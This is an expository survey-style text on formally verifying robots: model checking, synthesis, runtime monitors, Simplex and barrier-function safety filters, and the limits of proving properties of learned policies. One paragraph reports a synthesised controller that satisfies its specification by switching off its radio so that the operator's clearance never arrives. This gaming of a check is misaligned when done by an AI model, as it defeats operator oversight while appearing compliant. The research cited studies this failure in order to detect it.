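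Suppose the robot can reach the basement room by two routes. The short route goes through a cluttered storeroom and succeeds with probability 0.9. When it fails, half the time the robot can back out and take the long route, and otherwise it is stuck. The long route has three corridors, and the robot gets through each with probability 0.98, so the route succeeds with probability 0.98³, or about 0.941. A failure on the long route ends the mission, and a robot that has backed out of the storeroom doesn't try the short route again.

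Let V(s) be the highest probability of success the robot can achieve from state s. V is 1 at the goal and 0 when the robot is stuck. In every other state,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For each action, the formula averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and then it takes the best action. Working backwards from the goal gives two figures for the starting point:

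| First choice | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.98³ | 0.941 |
| Short route, then the long one if the robot can back out | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.941 | 0.947 |

The robot should therefore try the short route first. Many models contain loops, so their values depend on each other. One common method starts by setting every value except the goal's to 0, then recalculates every value until they stop changing.

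### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 0.9 for the storeroom is an estimate. If the true figure is 0.8, the same plan succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.941, or 0.894, and the robot should have taken the long route. A commander who required 0.9 would have had a valid proof that the plan met this requirement in the model, even though the plan's true probability of success was below 0.9.

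Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention parametric model checking, which can show how much an unknown probability affects the result. If the storeroom's probability of success is p, the plan succeeds with probability 0.471 + 0.529p. The two routes are equally good when p is about 0.889, so a small error in the estimate of 0.9 can reverse the choice. Trying the short route first raises the probability of success by 0.006 if the estimate is right, but lowers it by 0.047 if p is actually 0.8.

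If the robot got through the storeroom in 45 of 50 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for p would run from about 0.78 to 0.97. If the observed rate stayed at 0.9, engineers would need more than 2,500 trials to narrow the interval enough to exclude 0.889.

The alternative is to put the interval into the model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call models that represent this kind of uncertainty "uncertain (or robust) Markov models". For each action, the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow, then selects the action with the best worst case. With p as low as 0.78, trying the short route first gives 0.88 and the long route gives 0.941, so the long route is the cautious choice.

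The long route's figure is also an estimate. If the probability for each corridor could be as low as 0.95, the long route's worst case drops to 0.857. Trying the short route first then has a worst case of 0.874, so it is again the cautious choice. An engineer who puts an interval on only one route therefore biases the comparison against that route.

### From checking plans to building them

The two-route calculation produced a plan as well as checking it. Engineers call the automatic construction of a plan or controller from a requirement "synthesis". For models without probabilities, Tumova and colleagues describe a four-step method. The software turns the requirement into an automaton that accepts the runs satisfying it, combines the automaton with the robot model, searches the result for a path into a suitable loop, and extracts the robot's actions from that path and loop. For a patrol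 robot, the path might lead from the charger to the first room, and the loop might be its regular round. If the search finds no such path and loop, no plan in that model can meet the requirement. The engineer can then relax the requirement, add an assumption or give the robot another skill.

A model checker can also produce a plan if the engineer uses it to test the claim that success is impossible. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), Chandler, Porr and colleagues use this technique to get a robot out of dead ends. The counterexample is a sequence of moves that avoids the obstacles. In an earlier system with a standard checker, each plan took about 3 seconds, although the check itself needed only about 20 milliseconds, because the system also had to compile the model and pass messages. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a small checker into the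 robot's own code and gave it only a snapshot of the immediate surroundings. The method assumes that nothing nearby moves and that sensor and movement errors stay within known bounds.

Robots have used probabilistic synthesis outside the laboratory as well. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a project in which mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly recalculated their plans as their maps changed. They also cite a sea trial in which synthesised plans for underwater vehicles collecting sensor data outperformed plans designed by hand.

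A synthesised controller can satisfy its specification and still be useless. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generate supervisors, the programs that select which of a robot's abilities to use next and what to do when one fails. Their specifications have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the robot meets its guarantees". This is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making them false. Suppose the basement specification assumes that the operator eventually clears the robot to enter. If the robot can switch off its radio, it can prevent the clearance from arriving and satisfy the specification without leaving the doorway.

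Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing the assumptions and goals about retrying failed actions in six models, including a river-crossing puzzle and a quadcopter. One version produced working controllers in all six with both encodings tested. Another sometimes produced controllers that met their specification but entered cycles from which the goal was unreachable. The team's software now searches every finished strategy for such cycles and for deadlocks, and generates a program only if it finds none. The team also flew the quadcopter under the resulting supervisors. The guarantee covers the supervisor's decisions, given what the other programs report, but not whether the quadcopter can carry out a manoeuvre.

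### Too many states

Even a simple model can have too many states to check. Suppose a robot must search 20 rooms, and the model records only which room it is in and which rooms it has searched. There are 20 positions and 2²⁰ combinations of searched and unsearched rooms, which gives about 21 million states. With 30 rooms there are about 32 billion. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on exhaustive checking.

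Abstraction reduces the number of states by leaving out detail. In Trinh and colleagues' grid, five robots could occupy about 10¹⁷ combinations of cells, but the three configurations that passed needed only about 16,000 to 21,000 states each, because every robot followed a computed path from cell to cell. With ten robots, the checker generated 434,615 states. More robots or longer paths than that exhausted the computer's memory.

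An abstraction must not leave out the failure the engineer is looking for. Trinh and colleagues' robots scan their surroundings every 100 milliseconds, and the team requires each robot to take longer than two scans to cross a 25.5-centimetre cell, which limits its speed to 1.275 metres per second. A faster robot could pass through a cell between scans, and the proof about the grid would no longer apply.

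Engineers can also check the parts of a system separately. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues check the safety controller of a nuclear inspection robot on its own, which takes only 209 states. This kind of result depends on how the other parts behave, so engineers still have to show that those parts send the controller the inputs its model allows for.

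Theorem proving can establish a fact about every state of a program without listing the states, even if there are infinitely many. In the same way, a short algebraic argument shows that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. The disadvantage of theorem proving is that a person often has to supply the key steps of the proof.

Statistical model checking samples runs instead of searching exhaustively. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an assembly robot that drops its block half the time. The robot had to either complete the move or start a recovery within a time limit, and the tool estimated the probability that it would do so at 0.499. The sampled runs showed that the robot checked for a dropped block only before it began to move. The team changed one node of the robot's behaviour tree so that the robot kept checking, and the estimate rose to 1.

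An estimated probability of 1 is weaker than a proof. Henkel and colleagues set their tool to estimate probabilities to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, which by a standard formula requires about 18,400 runs, however large the model is. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would probably not appear among them. However, the method scales better to large models. On a grid-world test, the tool was slower than BehaVerify for grids up to about 110 cells across, but its running time grew linearly while BehaVerify's grew exponentially.

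### What researchers verify, and how

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2007 to 2024, narrowing 20,764 search results to 181 papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification, which checks a robot while it operates, and 18 used theorem proving. Plan synthesis appeared in 17 and controller synthesis in 15.

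The survey found growing use of synthesis and probabilistic methods. Runtime verification became much more common after 2013. Use of theorem proving has increased in recent years, which Azaiez and colleagues suggest may be a response to state explosion. Papers that combine several methods make up 17 per cent of the total, compared with 13 per cent in an earlier survey. Thirty-one papers cover robots with at least one component based on machine learning. The number of these papers has risen since 2018, but the highest annual count was only six, in 2024.

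Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the share of all three. They also searched more widely than the earlier survey, so the rise from 13 to 17 per cent may partly reflect the wider search. Model checking's lead is probably too large to be an artefact of the search, at least over the other two methods, because the search named them too. The figures count research papers, and a method popular with researchers may be rare on working robots.

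### Two inspection robots

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, verified a small safety program for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. In English, the requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Their model checker can't express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually":

G (too_close → F stopped).

The checker proved that whenever the program records that the robot is too close to something, it later records that the robot has stopped. The program's only rule sends the stop command and then records that the robot has stopped. The proof therefore doesn't show that the robot physically stops, and it would hold even if the brakes had failed.

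Benjumea and colleagues also proved that once the safety program requests a stop, the software that relays speed commands sends only zeros. Neither proof covers the processing of laser data, the delivery of messages between programs, or the operating system. The real robot stopped every time the team moved obstacles in front of it, which is some evidence that these parts worked too.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down in "Caution" mode when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. They used the model checker FDR4 to prove that the safety controller is deterministic and always has a possible next step. A second model, in PRISM, covers chance events such as radiation spikes and straying into a forbidden zone. Its results include the probability that the robot completes its route without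 entering such a zone. The team intends to use these results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of the PRISM formulas as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, but the formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A controller that ignored the first warning and responded to the second could satisfy it. G (warning → F caution) would be closer to the description.

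### Is the checked model the software that runs?

A proof about a model gives little assurance about a robot whose software behaves differently. Trinh and colleagues wrote their model and their robot code separately and synchronised them by hand, which they acknowledge is error-prone. To compare the two, they ran each of six configurations five times in simulation. All three configurations that the checker had rejected produced collisions, which is good evidence that the model captured some of the robot's actual behaviour. The three that it had approved produced none, but this is weaker evidence, because five runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 45 per cent.

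One approach is to generate the code from the checked model. Conner and colleagues' software converts each strategy that passes its audit into a state machine that runs under ROS 2, a widely used framework through which a robot's programs exchange messages. The software also simplifies the strategy, and the team gives a mathematical argument that this preserves its behaviour. Engineers still have to trust the code generator and the programs that carry out each action.

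Tools can also translate the robot's software into a model, as VIPARS does with MissionLab programs. AS2FM reads a behaviour tree from the same file that the robot uses, so the modelled tree always matches the robot's. But engineers must still describe by hand what each action and each ROS 2 program does. If a description omits a way an action can fail, the verification won't cover that failure. Automatic translation can also make state explosion worse. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that the PRISM model generated for a farm robot was larger than its developers had expected.

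Some checkers explore the program itself, so they don't need a separate model. Benjumea and colleagues checked their safety program this way, but not the software that passes on speed commands. That software is written in Python. They rewrote its logic in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved their result about the rewritten version.

Verification results can also depend on the framework that the robot's programs run on. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes reusable models that Dust and colleagues developed to check whether a ROS 2 program responds in time and whether its message queues overflow. They needed two versions of one model because an early release of ROS 2 checks its timers continuously, while later releases do so only at certain points. A timing proof for one release may therefore not hold for the next, even if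 the robot's own code is unchanged.

Code generation and translation cannot supply the model of the environment. Source files don't record how often a robot gets through the storeroom, so the 0.9 probability still has to come from trials.

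## Monitors and safety filters that act during the mission

Trials can give a probability only for the conditions tested. The robot may have crossed the storeroom nine times in ten last month, but today there may be a trolley in the aisle or water on the floor. Engineers can't list every such change in advance, and a model that included them all would have too many states to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models among the reasons that checks before deployment are incomplete, and recommends further checks during operation.

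A check during the mission needs a much less detailed model. If the sensors detect the trolley and the software can work out whether the robot is about to hit it, the probability of the trolley being there doesn't matter. The check also avoids state explosion because it follows only the actual run. However, it finds a problem only when the robot is already in the basement, perhaps with little time left to act.

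### Compiling a requirement into a monitor

A runtime monitor is software that watches the robot and reports any violation of a requirement or an assumption. Engineers can generate one from a temporal-logic formula, much as a model checker builds its automaton. For example, the rule that the robot must stay outside the room until the operator clears it to enter is written ¬inside U cleared. Its monitor has three states, "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated", and starts in "waiting". Several times a second, it checks whether clearance has arrived and whether the robot is inside. If clearance has arrived, it moves to "satisfied". If the robot is inside without clearance, it moves to "violated" and raises an alarm. Otherwise it stays in "waiting".

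Some formulas that suit a model checker are useless for a monitor. Benjumea and colleagues proved G (too_close → F stopped) for their inspection robot's safety program, which means that whenever the robot gets too close, it eventually stops. A monitor could never report a violation of this formula, because a robot that is still moving might stop later. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. If the robot has to stop within half a second, the monitor starts a timer when the robot gets too close and raises an alarm if the robot hasn't stopped when the timer runs out. A monitor for signal temporal logic can also report the remaining margin, which gives some warning before a violation.

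*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, covers two projects that used a tool called ROSMonitoring. One had 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, including where the gripper should make contact and how hard it should press. The monitors detected faults the researchers deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not fit the physical hardware's limits. The other project monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse.

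By the time a monitor reports a collision, the robot can no longer avoid it. Preventing a collision requires software that can predict it and take control of the robot.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the robot for as long as a simple one could still keep it safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one drives. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. According to *GURU* (2026), it goes back to work by Sha in 2001 and has since spread to flight control and spacecraft. Engineers have to verify only the safe controller and the switching rule, so the high-performance controller can be a neural network that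 nobody fully understands.

The switching rule depends on how much room the safe controller needs. Suppose the basement robot is driving towards a wall at speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate b, and it takes a time τ to sense the wall and apply them. Its stopping distance is

vτ + v² / (2b).

For a robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the second term is 1 metre. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.4 metres, so the monitor has to switch at least 1.4 metres from the wall. If the delay were left out and the monitor switched at 1 metre, the robot would hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. At 1 metre per second the robot needs only 0.45 metres, so a controller that slows down early enough can get close to the wall without the monitor taking over.

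The states from which the safe controller can bring the robot back to safety form its region of attraction. Engineers can certify only the part of this region that they can prove is safe. For example, if they must allow for a wet floor, they may certify braking of only 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs 2.4 metres to stop at that rate, so on a dry floor the monitor intervenes a metre sooner than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by constructing the region during the mission to suit current conditions and by switching between several safe controllers. In their tests, this method kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when the high-performance controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

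In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the robot is safe and stable again. Until then, that controller has no influence, even if a small correction to its command would have been enough to keep the robot safe.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors. It passes on safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe command, often with the nearest safe one. Many filters define "safe" with a control barrier function, a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

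dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by up to 2 metres per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres by only 0.1. The permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For the robot approaching the wall, a suitable margin is the distance that would remain if it braked fully now. Leaving out the delay, this is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall. If the robot accelerates at a rate a, then h changes at a rate of −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

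a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 2 metres per second, b = 2 metres per second squared and α = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter permits this at 5 metres. At 3 metres it holds the speed constant, at 2 metres it brakes at half strength, and at 1 metre it brakes fully. To allow for a delay, the engineer also subtracts the distance the robot travels before the brakes act.

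The condition protects the robot only if the robot always has an available command that satisfies it. If an engineer used the distance d as the margin and set α to 2 per second, the filter would let the robot drive at 2 metres per second until it was 1 metre from the wall. The filter would then require braking at 4 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver. Having several obstacles can cause the same problem. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, impose one condition per obstacle and note that this works only if some command satisfies them all. If there is a wall ahead and a trolley rolling up behind, no such command may exist.

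On real robots, h sometimes falls below zero. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), sensor noise and model errors briefly caused this as a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three drone flights without a collision, but in one the drone's centre came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The drone has a radius of 0.22 metres, so it missed by about 3 centimetres. It had that gap only because the engineers had set the boundary at 0.35 metres.

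### Finding the states that are already lost

An engineer can write down the margin for a wall by hand. For more complicated machines, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute one. The engineer supplies a model of how the robot moves and a function ℓ(s) that is negative whenever the robot has failed in state s. The computer then finds the value function V that satisfies

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) },

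where f(s, a) is the state that follows s if the robot takes action a. V(s) is the worst margin the robot will experience from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe.

In the wall example, ℓ is the distance d, and V is d − v²/(2b), the same margin as before. At 0.8 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, ℓ is 0.8 but V is −0.2. The robot hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid hitting it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) calls such states "doomed". A filter can let the controller act while V is above a small threshold, and otherwise take the action that leads to the highest V. The engineer can also set limits on disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and calculate V for the worst case within them.

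The standard method stores a value of V for every cell of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a state made up of distance and speed needs 10,000 cells. A drone's position and velocity in three-dimensional space make six dimensions, which need 100⁶, or a trillion, cells. At 4 bytes each, these would fill 4 terabytes, and the computer has to update every cell many times. The four-legged robot in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) has a 36-dimensional state, which would need 10⁷² cells.

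Engineers therefore simplify the model or approximate V. A simplified model of a walking robot depends on the controller that moves its legs, so a filter built for one controller may not keep the robot safe with another. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) trains a neural network on solutions for many settings. During the mission, the network uses the robot's recent observations to adapt to the current setting.

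A worst-case safety filter accounts only for the disturbances in its model. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to pass through four waypoints while a drone flew nearby. The drone kept a constant heading and speed during training, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random. After one such turn, the robot collided with the drone when using a reachability filter but avoided it when using the paper's proposed filter.

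### Filters that work from camera images

Both kinds of filter need a state, such as a distance and a speed, but a camera supplies only pixels. Some failures are also hard to express as distances. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts, including 1,000 with random movements and 150 in which the bag spilled, and labelled the images that showed a spill. From the recordings they trained a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. They learned V inside this model, so training the filter did not require the arm to spill more sweets.

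In a simulated driving task for which the exact answer could be computed, the camera-based filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting points where a perfect controller would always succeed. A learned filter with access to the car's true position kept it safe from 246, so most of the small loss came from using images.

Yoo and colleagues trained a safety filter to imitate another filter that knew the true positions of the robot and obstacles. In a simulator, this "teacher" filter applied barrier functions to those positions. A "student" network learned to reproduce the teacher's corrections from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the requested command. The teacher considered only obstacles that had appeared in those frames, since the student could not learn to react to anything else. The team then ran the student on a wheeled robot in three real places, with people walking nearby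 who had not appeared in the training data.

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, compared sensors on a Unitree G1, a 1.3-metre humanoid, with a bin in its path. The safety filters changed only the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds and left its joints to the built-in walking controller. Li trained the filters in simulation and then adjusted them with 157 recordings from the real robot.

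| Work | Robot and failure | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Arm, spilled sweets | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Yoo and colleagues | Wheeled robot, collision | 51 of 90 | 19 of 90 |
| Li, camera only | Humanoid, collision | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Li, laser scanner only | Humanoid, collision | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Li, camera and laser | Humanoid, collision | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

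The filters clearly helped, but some of the baselines were easy to beat. Li's unfiltered robot walked straight at the bin. Nakamura and colleagues trained their weak controller on unsafe movements, with the bag sealed so that nothing could fall out. Their well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The remaining failure rates are also far too high for work near people, since even one collision in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 40 per cent.

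None of these filters comes with a proof. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model, the failure labels or the learned V could each make their filter unsafe. It still worked when they changed the colour of the bag, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three stiffer bags of a different brand. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter can distinguish only situations that still differ after the network compresses the image. For example, if compression removes a thin cable on the floor, later steps cannot recover it.

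A safety filter normally has to be retrained when the user changes what counts as a failure. With *AnySafe* (2025), the user can instead give the filter an image of the new situation to avoid.

### What Safe-ROS verified

Benjumea and colleagues' nuclear inspection robot uses an architecture called Safe-ROS, which relies on a supervisor simple enough to verify rather than a learned filter. The robot, an AgileX Scout Mini, navigates with standard ROS packages that have not been formally verified. A separate safety program reads the laser scan and sends a stop signal when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres, and a relay then blocks the navigation software's speed commands. The requirement was to stop immediately, but the proof shows only that the safety program eventually records a stop.

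In simulation, the program stopped the robot so often that the team had to retune the navigation software to keep the robot farther from obstacles. The program still intervened several times after that, which suggests that the robot needed the program.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their proof leaves out sensor errors, late messages and imperfect brakes. They also ran the safety program and the navigation software on the same computer with the same laser scanner, although a final version should separate them. They note that a robot may stop beside a hazard, so stopping doesn't guarantee safety. A hardware cut-off could do what the present program does, and they hope to move on to more difficult responses, such as returning to the door.

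The missing deadline matters a great deal at 5 centimetres because, with the brakes and delay from the earlier example, a robot can stop in that distance only if it is moving at 0.2 metres per second or less. The relay they describe also differs from the one they verified. In their description, normal driving resumes when stop signals no longer arrive, but in the verified version it resumes only after an explicit message cancels the stop.

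### When a verified supervisor is enough

Benjumea and colleagues argue that a verified supervisor can preserve critical safety properties even when the software it supervises is unpredictable. If they are right, a team could retrain a robot's neural network without repeating the proof. But the supervisor also has to detect the danger, have a safe response available and have time to carry it out, and a proof about its decisions doesn't establish any of these.

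Li's results show that safety depends heavily on detection, since the same kind of filter allowed five collisions when it used a camera and one when it used a laser scanner. Sharing a sensor is a particular weakness because neither the navigation software nor the supervisor can detect a glass door that the scanner misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea from control to perception, using the principle that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail in the same way.

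A wheeled robot can usually make itself safe by stopping, but a humanoid may not be able to. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a standard industrial safety system around a Unitree G1. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety-rated computer sends the robot a stop command by radio. An ordinary machine would respond by cutting power, but a walking humanoid would then fall over. It has to keep its balance and, if one foot is in the air, finish the step before stopping. The safe response therefore relies on complex, uncertified software, whereas in Simplex the fallback is supposed to be the simple part.

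Ding and colleagues cite a conventional emergency stop whose power switches fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours, but no such figure exists for the humanoid's balancing software. The team interrupted communication in 12 trials, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. This result is encouraging but compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent.

Ding and colleagues put the humanoid's worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1 second for the robot's own movement. Their total appears to use the measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that their settings allow, it would be nearly 1.3 seconds. The safety standard they use assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so even a stopping time of 1.1 seconds requires the light curtain to be about 1.8 metres from the hazard, while the whole work cell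 measures 3 by 1.5 metres.

If all these conditions hold, the supervisor makes the unverified controller acceptable with respect to the hazards the supervisor covers, but it does not ensure that the mission succeeds. In the real-world trials by Yoo and colleagues, the filter raised successful runs from 37 to 62 out of 90, but runs that timed out rose from 2 to 9. In one of their simulated settings, the teacher filter prevented collisions in 96 of 100 runs, but the robot reached its goal in only 49. An older type of filter in the same setting raised collision-free runs from 70 to 82 but reduced successes from 38 to 14.

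Some filters take the task into account. In *Winning a Won Game*, a robot that had to jump across a gap rarely succeeded with a filter that only avoided failure, but did so much more often when the filter also required it to reach the far side and stay safe after landing. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the filter exempts the operator's selected target from contact avoidance, because the robot has to touch a switch to operate it.

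A robot that waits safely behind a trolley in the basement until its 100 seconds run out has failed its mission. The commander also cannot rely on a success probability of 0.8 that engineers derived without the filter, because the filter changes how the robot moves. The engineers would have to repeat the analysis or the trials with the filter running.

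## Evidence for robots controlled by learned policies

Engineers can repeat an analysis only if they have a program or a model to analyse. Many recent robots instead run a learned policy, usually a neural network trained on recorded examples to turn observations into actions. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "drive up to the red container", and outputs robot movements. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) describes a policy of this general kind for robot arms. The policy predicts the next 16 small movements, and the robot carries out eight of them before running the network again on new images.

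If a learned policy controlled the basement robot, VIPARS would have no diagram of behaviours to translate. The policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, don't correspond to rules an engineer could read. The commander would need either a proof about the network or a record of how often the robot succeeds.

### Why learned policies resist proof

A proof needs a precise requirement. Benjumea and colleagues could write one for their inspection robot because its laser scanner reports distances, so they could define "too close" as less than 5 centimetres. With a camera, the requirement might be "stop if the image shows a person in the doorway". A 224 by 224 pixel colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can write down which lists show a person. An engineer could train a second network to recognise people, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

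*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) reports that π0.5, a vision-language-action model, can behave very differently when given instructions with nearly the same meaning. Sometimes it ignores the instruction altogether. Evidence that a robot follows "put the bowls away" may therefore not apply when the operator phrases the request differently.

Network size is another obstacle to verification. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations, but Manganaris and colleagues report that many tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. The best robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which have more complicated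 structures and are much larger. For example, OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has about 7 billion parameters.

A proof about the robot's behaviour also needs a model of the environment, and physical contact and people are hard to model. When a gripper touches an object, a millimetre's difference in position can decide whether the object slips, and no equation predicts a person's next step. If the robot uses a camera, the model must also supply the image it would see after every movement. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that existing tools have made good progress with controllers that receive a short list of numbers, such as position and velocity. For camera-based controllers, its method trains a network to generate the images. A proof that uses generated images applies to the real robot only if the real images are similar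 enough to them.

### What neural-network verifiers can do

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it doesn't. The simplest method calculates the range of each unit's value in turn. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy x, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0, but this method uses only the range of each copy, 0 to 1, so it can only show that the output lies between −1 and 1.

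Better tools track how each unit depends on the input, which gives the exact answer in this example. When the bounds are still too loose, these tools split the problem into smaller cases and recompute the bounds for each. This works well with a few inputs, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the problems that current verification tools attempt. Some of these problems come from robotics or aviation.

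| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice is right in specified encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the image's label |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simpler model |
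| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Pixel changes don't alter the image's label |

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with either a proof or a counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. Verifiers can therefore solve most of the competition's problems, and new verifiers have become quicker to write.

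The problems set for the larger networks, however, are narrow. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. The designers of the vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers, and the resulting models classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Another benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot travelling at half a metre per second covers in 20 microseconds.

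Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small images into ten categories. When the training allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network classified 84 per cent of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

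*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certification to the first two attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. This falls far short of proving how a robot controlled by a much larger model will move.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition, one of the leading tools gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. They point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a boundary may differ on the real machine.

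### Proving something about a small part

An engineer can avoid verifying a large network by having a small one choose the final command. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a version of this design called FEARL. A large model processes the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module with only two layers of 32 units. The module combines these numbers with readings from a sensor such as a laser scanner and chooses the robot's action.

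The engineer states the requirement in terms of sensor readings, for example that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The verifier then checks the module for every list the large model could send. If the requirement holds for all of them, it holds even when the large model misinterprets the scene.

In four simulated set-ups, Corsi and colleagues certified between 79 and 99 per cent of the module's possible inputs. Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Their method is statistical and is designed to give 99.99 per cent confidence that no more than 0.5 per cent of the certified region is unsafe. For the remaining inputs, the robot relies on a safety filter. With SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, the filter reduced violations from 2.7 per cent of episodes to none, but success fell from 80 to 68 per cent.

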